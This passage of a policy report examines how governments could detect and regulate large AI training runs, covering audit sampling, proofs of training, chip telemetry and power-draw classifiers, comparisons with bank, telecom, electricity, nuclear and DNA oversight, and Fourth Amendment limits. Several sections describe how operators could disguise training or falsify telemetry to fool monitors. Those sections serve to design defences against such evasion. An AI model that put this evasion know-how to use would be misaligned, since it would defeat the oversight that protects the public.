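| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

A sample of 300 records works practically as well for 30 million records as for 30,000, provided the hidden run accounts for the same share of them. But a run of a given size makes up a smaller share of a larger company's records. Suppose every chip produces one record an hour. At a company with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run on 1,000 of them accounts for 1% of the records, and at 40% utilisation it reaches 10^25 FLOP in about nine and a half months. At a company with a million chips, the same run accounts for 0.1% of the records, and officials need to sample about 3,000 instead of 300 to have the same chance of finding it.

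Shavit's estimates for inspecting chips follow the same pattern. They assume that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. To catch runs well above 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year if the owner has 100,000 chips, and about 77,000 if the owner has ten million.

The formula depends on several assumptions, and a determined cheat would attack each of them.

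The developer must not be able to predict which records officials will sample, or change the records after the sample is drawn. Hashes deal with this fairly well if the developer has to submit them during the run.

Each check must also recognise a false record when it examines one. If checks catch only half of the false records they examine, checking 300 records gives a 78% chance of detection, and officials need to check about 600 to get back to 95%. No number of checks will catch a developer who can forge perfect records.

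The checks must also pass honest records. If hardware faults make one honest record in a thousand fail, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya worries that a cheat could then blame a real mismatch on a fault, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating failures.

The hardest assumption to secure is that the hidden run appears in the records. If the developer used a data centre that officials don't know about, f is zero and officials can't find the run by sampling. A reader raised this objection on the online version of Cankaya's paper, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, and the reply acknowledged the problem as very important but treated it as out of scope. Shavit would track chips from the factory to their owners. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds satellite images, inspections of suspect sites, and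 checks for hidden rooms during construction.

### What researchers had built by 2026

Liu and Sharma have the most complete working system. It fingerprints the weights after every update and replays a random 1% of the updates. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights by secretly swapping, adding and removing training data. It caught the cheating almost every time when enough data was changed to affect the model, judging by earlier research on data poisoning. The system increased the 2-billion-weight model's training time by at most 19% and its memory use by at most 11%.

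Replaying so few updates is enough when a developer makes many false ones. The sampling formula gives about a 95% chance that the system replays at least one of 300 false updates, though it would usually not replay a single false update.

These are good results, but Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times larger than the biggest model tested. Liu and Sharma also designed the system to let honest researchers prove which data they used. The fast version relies on a disguised program on the developer's own machine, and they assume the developer cannot forge or modify it. That assumption is probably safe enough for a public leaderboard, but a company hiding a billion-dollar run would have much more reason to tamper with the program. The system certifies only the run it monitors, so it cannot show that the developer did no other training.

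Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for trusted programs or clusters, because they let a developer prove mathematically that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data. But they are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Even at that speed, proofs could be used to check a random sample of a model's answers. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them to prove about 11,000 answers a day. If every proof succeeded, officials could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all answers broke the rules.

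Training is much harder to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that such proofs would make a training run about 500,000 times more expensive. They think their own design, which they have not built, could cut the extra cost on the training side to between 2% and 10%, and that a usable prototype would take about three years. The design does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. They acknowledge that both are increasingly important at the frontier.

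Another kind of proof takes less computation because it covers the trained model rather than the training process. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer can prove that a particular set of secret weights achieves a stated score on texts the auditor specifies. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the computation needed for this kind of proof does not grow with the number of training steps. An auditor would learn something about the model's performance but not how much computing went into training it, and would still need to know that the company actually uses these weights.

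Ansari concludes that proofs of training still need research and development, and rates only one of six verification methods, physical inspection, as ready to use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is more optimistic and finds that governments could check compliance with many possible agreements without speculative technology. The two assessments are compatible, because inspectors can count chips without cryptography. Proving what a company trained on those chips is much harder, and nobody has yet done it for a frontier model.

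## Whether an overseer can tell what a computer is doing without reading its data

Officials learn little about a future model from its source code, and to check a developer's logs properly they have to re-run parts of the computation the logs record. Both methods put trade secrets at risk. If an overseer could recognise a training run from outside, for instance by its electricity use, nobody would have to hand over code or private data. The overseer could be a government inspector or a cloud provider checking its customers' reports.

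An overseer can use billing records to work out the maximum amount of computing a customer could have done, but the records don't reliably show whether the customer was training a model or running one, because running a popular chatbot may take as many chips as a training run. The overseer needs signals from the machines to tell the difference.

### Why training looks different

Each training cycle has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, in which the program calculates how to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Inference uses only forward passes.

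In a large training run, thousands of chips go through this cycle together. They calculate at high power, then pause to exchange results, because they must all start the next cycle with the same weights. A cycle often takes about a second, and the run repeats it for weeks. Inference is less regular because the chips handle requests as they arrive.

| Signal | Large training run | Inference for many users |
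|---|---|---|
| Billing | Thousands of linked chips for weeks or months | Any number of chips, often varying with demand |
| Chip readings | Steady, heavy use | Use that varies with the requests |
| Network traffic | Regular bursts within a fixed group of chips, little contact with the internet | Constant exchange with users |
| Power draw | Rises and falls in a steady rhythm | Fluctuates without a steady rhythm |

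### Readings from the chips

Nvidia's chips report their temperature, power draw and clock speed, how busy they are, and how much data they send and receive. These readings, called telemetry, reveal nothing directly about the customer's code or data. Collecting them once a second does not slow the job.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. They ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 other workloads, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of Nvidia chip. The classifier correctly judged whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. It was more than 99% accurate on types of chip it had not learned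 from.

Of the 93 training workloads, 59 were disguised as something else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them. The classifier's accuracy averaged 92.2% on kinds of disguise it had not yet been trained on. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, which assumed a cheat who had studied the classifier's inner workings. The classifier did much better on disguised jobs that used several chips at once, catching at least 99.6% of them. That is encouraging because every large training run uses many chips, but the biggest machine in the experiment had only eight.

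Training needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that training can therefore never be fully hidden. But an overseer who sees only a chip's energy use does not know how much text it processed, and a chip running inference on three times as much text could use just as much energy.

The bigger weakness is that whoever controls the machine can falsify telemetry, because it passes through software. This matters less when a cloud provider monitors a customer, because the provider normally controls the machine. But a government monitoring Google on Google's own computers would need chips that protect their readings from the owner, and no such chips are available yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for substitutes that work when neither the chip nor the machine around it can be trusted.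 The method measures a chip's timing and memory behavior, which gives statistical hints of activity rather than proof.

### Traffic between the machines

Cloud providers can also watch the traffic between chips. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to find out why customers' training jobs were running slowly. The customers did not share their code or settings, so the system uses only network records of which machines exchanged data, when, how much and for how long. Chips working on the same job communicate only with each other, so the system can sort tens of thousands of chips into separate jobs. In tests it identified every training job correctly from one minute of traffic. It has been running since October 2024 on a platform with hundreds of users.

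A provider could use the same method to tell one large job from twenty small ones. Applying a compute threshold requires that distinction, and a customer's bill doesn't show it. But the platform is meant for training, so the system never had to distinguish training from inference, and its users had no reason to hide anything.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose watching the border of a whole cluster. Their design, meant mainly for clusters that serve chatbots and similar products, would work like this:

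1. A gateway copies everything that enters or leaves the cluster.
2. It calculates a hash of each piece of traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes.
3. The operator stores the traffic itself.
4. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work really produces those results.

The inspectors never read the data. An operator could still run a secret job inside the cluster, but would have trouble getting the results out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 40 megabits a second could still leak unnoticed from a cluster of 200,000 chips, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in under three days. Nobody has built the gateway. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, which guards and inspections would have to ensure.

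### Power and current

A government that does not trust the operator's software can attach its own power meter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current millions of times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. Weight updates were particularly easy to recognise because the chip is then mostly moving data and draws less power.

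They then recorded another 680 traces, using four kinds of disguise that an uncooperative operator might try. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, even when it had not seen that kind before. Under the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which is a considerable deterrent for a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

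Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need such examples. The operator declares what a chip will be doing, inspectors record the chip's current while it does that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current differs from the recording. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of current data from one H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

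However, the monitor's reliability depends on the reference recording. When that recording included training, the monitor classified training as normal. It then missed hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign of a problem. An incomplete recording was less dangerous in most tests, because the monitor kept raising alarms about permitted work that was missing from the recording. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and occasionally run known training to check that the alarm goes off, although some of the corrupted monitors would also pass that check.

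The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was busy for only about 28 minutes of that time. That is much too short to show how often a busy chip would cause false alarms.

Inspectors would find it much easier to put one meter on a building than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in a data centre's total power draw. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of the eight kinds of disguise they tried, only one worked well. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In a small experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computing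 needed to reach the same result.

These results come from a simulation, because companies keep measurements from real data centres secret. Other things can also produce a steady rhythm, including some kinds of inference and a chip's own power management. A data centre may also install equipment to even out its power draw for the electricity grid, and this equipment could erase the rhythm. Inspectors would then have to put their meter closer to the chips.

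Power draw is a poor measure of how much computing a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy an Nvidia A100 needs for one operation varies about 25-fold, mainly with the precision of the numbers. In the worst case, even a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work exceeding the chip's full capacity in its declared number format. If inspectors can re-run the declared work and know the chip's operating conditions, the work that could be hidden falls to about 6% of capacity. Power readings therefore complement bills, because they give evidence of the type of computing while a bill limits how much could have taken place.

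All these methods require the overseer to know where the chips are. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) considers whether electricity companies could find secret sites. Even 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. That would stand out at a private home and at most businesses, which use far less power at night, but not if a small site shared a meter with a much larger customer. Officials would have to inspect buildings to find such sites, and in many scenarios the number of inspections would be on the scale of the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections that the US government carries out each year.

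### False alarms across a million jobs

A false-alarm rate of 3% would be a serious problem at a large cloud provider. Suppose a provider runs a million jobs a year, and 100 of them are training runs that customers have disguised as something else. The provider checks every job with a classifier as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's. If the disguises make no difference, the classifier catches 99 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 999,900 jobs, or about 30,600, so only one alarm in 310 is real. If each alarm takes two hours to investigate, the provider needs about 30 full-time investigators.

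| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Hidden runs caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 30,597 | 99 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The error rate would have to fall about 300-fold before half of the alarms were real. Monitoring each chip separately has the same problem. One alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate, 100,000 chips would set off about 11,000 alarms an hour.

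The best remedy is to check far fewer jobs. If the provider first uses its billing records to pick out, say, the 500 jobs that used more than a thousand chips, the same classifier produces about 15 false alarms a year, and someone can call those customers. Longer observation also helps. The simulated data-centre meter reached a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run by combining a whole day of readings. A second signal would help less than expected, because an innocent job that resembles training in the chip's sensor readings will often resemble it in power readings too.

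### From one chip to a shared data centre

The experiments are good evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace, but weak evidence of how well an overseer would do in a large commercial data centre. Each study used only one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's models had at most 21 billion weights, and Kimpson's had 168 million. In both studies, the experimenters ran every job themselves and knew what each one was.

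In April 2026, Ansari rated workload classification as ready to use when the operator cooperates, but not yet when the operator cheats. Earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy on a large set of university computing jobs. At the time, no one had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power draw. The autumn experiments have begun to provide them, but not with data from a real facility.

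Scale could make detection easier, because thousands of chips working in step produce a stronger rhythm than one chip. But detection is harder in a shared building, where the meter measures all tenants together and many of them will be training models lawfully. The meter also cannot show which tenant is responsible. In most of the simulations, the hidden run used nine-tenths of the AI power. The method still worked when the share was a fifth, but a run that used 2% of a giant data centre's power would be much harder to detect.

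Kimpson's approach has a different problem in a shared building, because inspectors would have to record every kind of permitted work. That might be manageable for a company that runs a few products on its own machines, but a cloud provider's customers change their programs daily, and each change could set off an alarm. In the experiment, the monitor's alarm stayed on almost the whole time the chip ran ordinary calculations that nobody had declared.

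The best signal depends on who owns the machines. In a shared cloud, billing and network records already separate one tenant from another, and the provider can collect them without new equipment. External meters make more sense at a site that one company owns and uses for a few declared purposes, where the government has no independent provider to ask.

Some training also looks more like inference. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of the run producing practice answers, which is inference, even though the run's purpose is to change the weights. Developers now rely heavily on this method, but neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included it among their ordinary training jobs. Their detection rates apply only to the older kind of training until someone tests reinforcement learning.

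### What the signals give away

An overseer can learn private information without reading a computer's data. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examined encrypted messages between AI models and groups of AI agents, programs that use the models to carry out tasks. An observer could identify which task the agents were doing about 85% of the time from the pattern of the messages alone, compared with 10% by guessing. Gargiulo and Kulp point to earlier research that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of models, as well as text that users had typed.

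Very detailed measurements are therefore sensitive data, but overseers may not need so much detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second. A law could limit how finely inspectors may measure and require them to keep only the result, though it would be sensible to test first how much private information the coarser data still contains.

### Purpose and danger

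No signal shows why someone is training a model or what the model will be able to do. Two companies could rent the same number of chips for the same two months, one to predict the weather and the other to design viruses, and an overseer might be unable to tell which was which.

The signals do not even show whether a run produced a usable model. Kimpson included a training run that threw away every change to the weights, so the model learned nothing, and the monitor flagged it like the others. An alarm can give officials a reason to question the developer, but somebody still has to test the model to find out whether it is dangerous.

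## How banks, telephone networks, electricity and nuclear material are regulated

An overseer monitoring chips may be able to tell that a customer is training a model, but not what the model is for. Banks have a similar problem, because a payment for fertiliser looks the same whether the buyer is a farmer or a bomb-maker. Governments still require banks to monitor their customers, and Egan and Heim modelled their cloud scheme on banking. If other infrastructure is regulated this way too, state control over computing would not be unusual.

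Asking the same questions about each industry helps test that. Must the supplier identify its customers? Does it record what they use and report it to the state? Does anyone have to approve the use beforehand? Who can cut off the supply?

### Banks

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has extended several times, makes American banks collect information for investigators but does not require anyone to approve payments in advance. Before opening an account, a bank must get the customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number, and then verify them. It must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. If it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime, it must file a suspicious-activity report, usually within 30 days, and may not tell the customer.

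The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports, from about 335,000 banks and other businesses. Officials do not need a warrant to search the data, and they did so 63.9 million times that year. The Supreme Court upheld the reporting system in 1974.

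The evidence that the reports help is mixed. In fiscal 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people whose cases were linked to the reports, and 11.7% of new criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began with one. Investigators use the data a great deal, but it is less clear how many cases would have failed without it. Congress's audit office, GAO, has found that the government does not consistently track the results of its work against illicit finance.

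Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Act doesn't work. The second number in the title is weaker than it looks. It is an estimate for the IRS alone, and it matches only the investigations that began with a suspicious-activity report. Anthony assumes 2,631 IRS investigations in 2025. Of these, 11.7% would have begun with a report of some kind, and 89.3% of that group with a suspicious-activity report:

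2,631 × 0.117 × 0.893 ≈ 275

Counting every kind of report gives about 308, and the FBI has not said how many of its own cases began this way.

Anthony's argument about warrants is better. Most reports seem to become useful only once investigators suspect somebody, and by then they could ask a judge for that person's records. Applied to computing, this favours leaving usage records with cloud providers until officials have a reason to ask for them. Banks already have a similar system, in which investigators send names through FinCEN and the banks search their own files. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 matches. Another provision gives banks legal cover to warn each other about suspicious customers, and Egan and Heim want roughly the same for cloud providers.

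Anthony cites a figure of $59 billion a year for the cost of compliance, from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services. At 11 banks GAO examined, identity checks made up an average of 29% of direct costs in 2018, and reporting made up 28%. Much of the burden comes from the number of people covered, which the law has allowed to grow. According to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), the $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and would have been $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. The higher threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of the cash reports.

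Banks filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal 2014–2023, by GAO's count, and agencies opened only about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. The 5.4% figure understates how much the reports are used, because some agencies search the data through their own systems, which accounted for 96% of all searches in 2025. A compute threshold that Congress set and never updated would go out of date much faster than the cash threshold did.

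Private companies required to monitor their customers may also monitor too little or act too cautiously. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 after leaving about 92% of its transaction volume out of its automatic monitoring for six years. Its fine accounts for nearly all of the $1.3 billion in penalties that FinCEN imposed in fiscal 2025. A cloud provider with a stake in its largest customer would have an even stronger reason to neglect monitoring. A bank that fears a penalty may instead close a lawful customer's account.

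The state can also cut people off from the banking system. The Treasury freezes the assets of people on its sanctions lists, and in October 2025 FinCEN barred the Cambodian company Huione Group from the American financial system.

### Telephone networks

A telephone company is a common carrier, so under the Communications Act of 1934 it must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, at reasonable rates and without unjust discrimination. It doesn't ask what a call is about. American shops have long sold prepaid phones without checking identification, although many other countries require a check. Carriers must keep billing records of long-distance calls for 18 months, including the phone numbers, times and durations.

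Telephone carriers normally hand over call records only on a lawful demand. But after the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency collected Americans' call records in bulk until Congress ended the practice in 2015. Even if cloud providers were only asked to store usage data, the government might later collect it in bulk too.

Investigators generally need a court order to listen to a call. Digital switches were making taps harder by the early 1990s, so Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). It requires carriers to build networks that can isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to investigators. A carrier's employee must activate the tap. Officials may not dictate equipment design, and a carrier does not have to decrypt a message if only the customer has the key. A similar law for cloud providers would therefore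 give officials usage data but little readable content from customers who use confidential computing.

In 2024, investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into several American telephone companies. According to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the FBI confirmed in 2025 that the hackers had copied information from wiretap systems used by American law enforcement. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its agents the United States was watching.

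Security agencies have traced many of the group's break-ins to known flaws in routers and other network equipment, and the case does not show that the wiretap systems let the hackers in. Critics of built-in access can still fairly cite it, because that access made the break-ins more damaging by putting sensitive information about investigations within the hackers' reach.

In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that CALEA also requires carriers to protect their networks from intruders. The FCC rescinded that ruling on 20 November 2025, saying that it misread the Act and that the security rules proposed alongside it would not have worked (FCC, 2025). The vote followed party lines and ended a proposal to make carriers certify every year that they had a plan for managing cybersecurity risks (The Record, *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon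 telecom breaches*, 2025). Anna M. Gomez, the commission's Democratic member, argued that the Salt Typhoon hack had shown how little pressure companies were under to fix their weaknesses (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025).

More than thirty years after Congress required carriers to make wiretapping possible, officials were still arguing over whether the same law required carriers to keep intruders out. A law that gave officials a permanent connection to cloud providers' logs should state from the start whether providers must secure it against intruders. It would be safer still to have no permanent connection and have providers send a file when they receive a lawful request.

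Carriers can disconnect customers who don't pay or who make illegal calls. The Communications Act also lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, so there is precedent for a power to shut down a general-purpose network.

### Electricity

Electricity companies meter their customers because they bill by the kilowatt-hour. In most of the United States, a local utility has a duty to serve, which means it must connect anyone in its area who pays and meets the technical rules, at rates that a state commission approves. Nobody reviews what a customer wants the power for. Police sometimes ask for meter readings, for example to look for indoor cannabis farms.

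Electricity regulation is mostly about keeping the grid running. Under a 2005 law, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes binding reliability standards, which a federal commission approves. Violators can face fines of more than $1 million a day. When supply falls short, grid operators can order utilities to cut customers off, as happened to millions of Texans in February 2021.

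Texas went further in 2025 with a law requiring new customers that use 75 megawatts or more to be able to reduce their demand or disconnect when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. Seventy-five megawatts is enough to power about 54,000 H100s with their cooling and networking. Texas therefore already has a way to stop some very large AI data centres, but the law applies regardless of what the machines compute, so it also covers bitcoin mines.

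A customer that large also has to wait for permission to connect, sometimes for years, while engineers study whether the grid can carry the load. This is prior approval based on size, as a permit for training above a compute threshold would be. But an official reviewing a training plan can't calculate whether the model will be dangerous in the way that engineers can calculate whether a power line will overload.

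The duty to serve would be hard to reconcile with some proposals for cloud providers. Amazon was able to drop the social network Parler in January 2021 because a cloud company, unlike a utility, may choose its customers. If cloud companies were common carriers, Google would have to rent chips to Anthropic on fair terms, and a provider could not turn away a lawful developer because of a vague warning sign. Making them common carriers would probably require an act of Congress, because a federal appeals court held in January 2025 that even companies selling internet access are not common carriers under the current statute.

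### Nuclear material

Private companies and universities may not hold plutonium or enriched uranium without a licence, usually from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The licence states what material they may have, how much, where and for what use. An applicant must show that it can handle the material safely and, for larger amounts, how it will guard the material and keep track of it. A company that wants to run a power reactor needs permission both to build it and to operate it, and the commission stations inspectors at the plant.

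Licensees with more than small amounts must count their stock at least once a year and compare it with their records:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40 and ships 35. It should have 105 left. If it finds 104.9, 0.1 kilograms is missing. Small differences are normal because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of pipes, but the plant must explain large ones.

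Officials could count AI chips in much the same way. They could also compare the chip-hours available at a site with the jobs its owner declares. They could not track model weights this way, because a thief can copy them and leave the original file in place.

The rules for nuclear material depend on its type and amount. A university may hold up to 1.5 kilograms of natural uranium powder under a general licence, which requires no application. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

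Approval of new reactors has been slow enough to become a political issue. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. AI permits would likely draw similar complaints, especially because a training run becomes obsolete much sooner than a reactor does.

### DNA made to order

Biologists can send a company a DNA sequence online and receive the physical DNA by post. Most orders are harmless, but someone could use the service to build a dangerous virus. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without properly vetting the buyer. Leading suppliers then began to check orders and customers voluntarily.

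The White House replaced its earlier rules on 5 November 2026 with a policy for buyers that receive federal money for life-science research. They will have to buy from approved suppliers, which must do the following, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (DNA or RNA letters) to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified
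- verify who the customer is
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep the records for at least eight years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A buyer that breaks it can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explains in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

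The policy does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers. Neither it nor a House counterpart has passed. No country had made screening mandatory when *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* went to press in early 2026.

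That may change. The EU is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, which Mehta and Hopkins expect it to adopt in 2027. British ministers were also considering legislation in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Even large American suppliers support a mandatory rule, partly because they now compete with companies that skip the checks.

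DNA screening comes closest to the more demanding proposals for AI computing. The new policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, they must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. An AI chip that blocked unapproved training runs from starting would work on the same principle.

A DNA screener can compare an order with a list of sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and can usually approve an ordinary order automatically. No such list exists for training programs, since the same program can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one. However, Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools could make it easier to design DNA sequences that do not match the lists. A customer can also split a DNA order among several suppliers, much as a developer might split a training run.

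The United States is stricter about the pathogens themselves. Laboratories must register with the government under the Federal Select Agent Program before they may possess certain dangerous germs and toxins. This programme is the only federal law that enforces biosafety and biosecurity, according to Legis1 (2026), which cites a July report from the Congressional Research Service.

### The cases compared

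The DNA row shows the American policy as it will apply to federally funded buyers from October 2027. The last row shows a domestic developer's position in December 2026.

| Supply | Must the supplier identify customers? | Does it record use? | Does the state receive reports? | Does anyone approve use in advance? | Who can cut off supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes, on large cash payments and suspicious activity | No | The bank, the Treasury or a court |
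| Telephone service | Not always, as with prepaid phones | Yes, numbers and times but not content | Only on a lawful demand | No | The carrier, or the president in wartime |
| Electricity | For billing | Yes, the amount and often the time | Only on a lawful demand | Only the connection of very large users | The utility, or the grid operator in an emergency |
| Nuclear material | Yes, both sides need a licence | Yes | Yes, on stocks and transfers | Yes, the regulator | The regulator |
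| DNA orders | Yes | Yes, for eight years | Yes, on flagged orders | Yes, a verified screener | The supplier |
| Large-scale AI computing | For billing and sanctions checks | Yes, for billing | No | No | The provider, under its contract |

Governments heavily regulate the suppliers of general-purpose inputs. A bank needs a charter, and a utility needs approval for its rates. Their customers can mostly use the money, phone line or power as they like, and can be prosecuted afterwards if they commit a crime. When the input is itself dangerous, as plutonium is, officials approve its use in advance. DNA falls in between, because only a few sequences are dangerous.

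A radio station needs a licence before it broadcasts, even though radio waves are harmless and have many uses, because two stations on the same frequency drown each other out. Large electricity customers need approval for a similar reason, since an overloaded grid fails for everyone. A training run does not interfere with other people's computing in this way, so a permit for training would need a different justification.

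By this comparison, requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers and keep their billing records would be ordinary. Requiring reports to the state on computing use above a threshold would also be ordinary, though the rules for telephones and electricity don't go that far. Requiring prior approval would be unusual unless large-scale AI computing is comparable to plutonium.

### Is a large cluster more like electricity or plutonium?

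The best argument for treating AI computing like electricity is that chips do nothing harmful on their own and most of their uses are lawful and useful. The same cluster can forecast the weather one month and train a chatbot the next. If somebody uses chips to build a weapon, the harm comes from the weapon and the person's intentions, and a regulator can't detect either by counting chips. Requiring approval for every large run would therefore mostly delay harmless work.

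Supporters of permits can answer that a large enough quantity of an input calls for different rules. The law treats a jar of natural uranium very differently from a stock of highly enriched uranium, although both are the same element. Likewise, sixteen H100s are ordinary research equipment, but hardly anyone needs 100,000 linked chips for months except to build or run the most capable models. Like the plants that make fissile material, these clusters are expensive and few organizations have them. Because a finished model is so easy to copy, regulating only finished models would be like regulating bombs but letting anyone make plutonium.

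This is a serious argument, but the comparison with plutonium is weak on where to set the threshold for requiring a permit. The minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable because it depends on physics, but no one knows of a similar amount of computing that makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing whatever that amount is. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about four times the computing at which the Sanders and Casar bill would require approval, and its publication in 2024 has led to no known catastrophe. Congress also had much better evidence of danger when it put fissile material under government control in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

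At the thresholds now under discussion, large clusters look more like electricity than plutonium. That could change if tests showed that models above a certain size were consistently dangerous. For now, a better counterpart to plutonium would be a finished model that tests have shown can help people make biological weapons. A government could control who may hold such a model's weights, much as it registers laboratories that keep dangerous germs without licensing every incubator. But someone might steal the model before the tests were finished.

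## Whether demands for logs and code are unlawful searches

Much of American law on official demands for data comes from court cases about bank and telephone records. The rulings in those cases suggest that officials could require a cloud provider to report who rents its chips and for how long. Officials would have much more trouble making the provider hand over a customer's code, training data or model weights.

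The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. When someone challenges a demand for data, a court asks:

1. Did the government do the searching, or did a private company do it on the government's behalf?
2. Was it a search? Officials conduct one when they intrude on somebody's property to get information, or when they invade an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.
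3. Was the search reasonable? In a criminal investigation, officials usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause. For business records and safety inspections, courts often accept less.

A demand can therefore be a search and still be lawful.

### Records that a company holds about its customers

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his bank's copies of his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the bank the information. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled from his home telephone, which the telephone company had recorded at the request of police who had no warrant. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine.

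The Court refused to extend the doctrine to mobile-phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). A week of these records can show where a person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, and people who carry phones can't easily avoid creating them. Police now generally need a warrant to get them.

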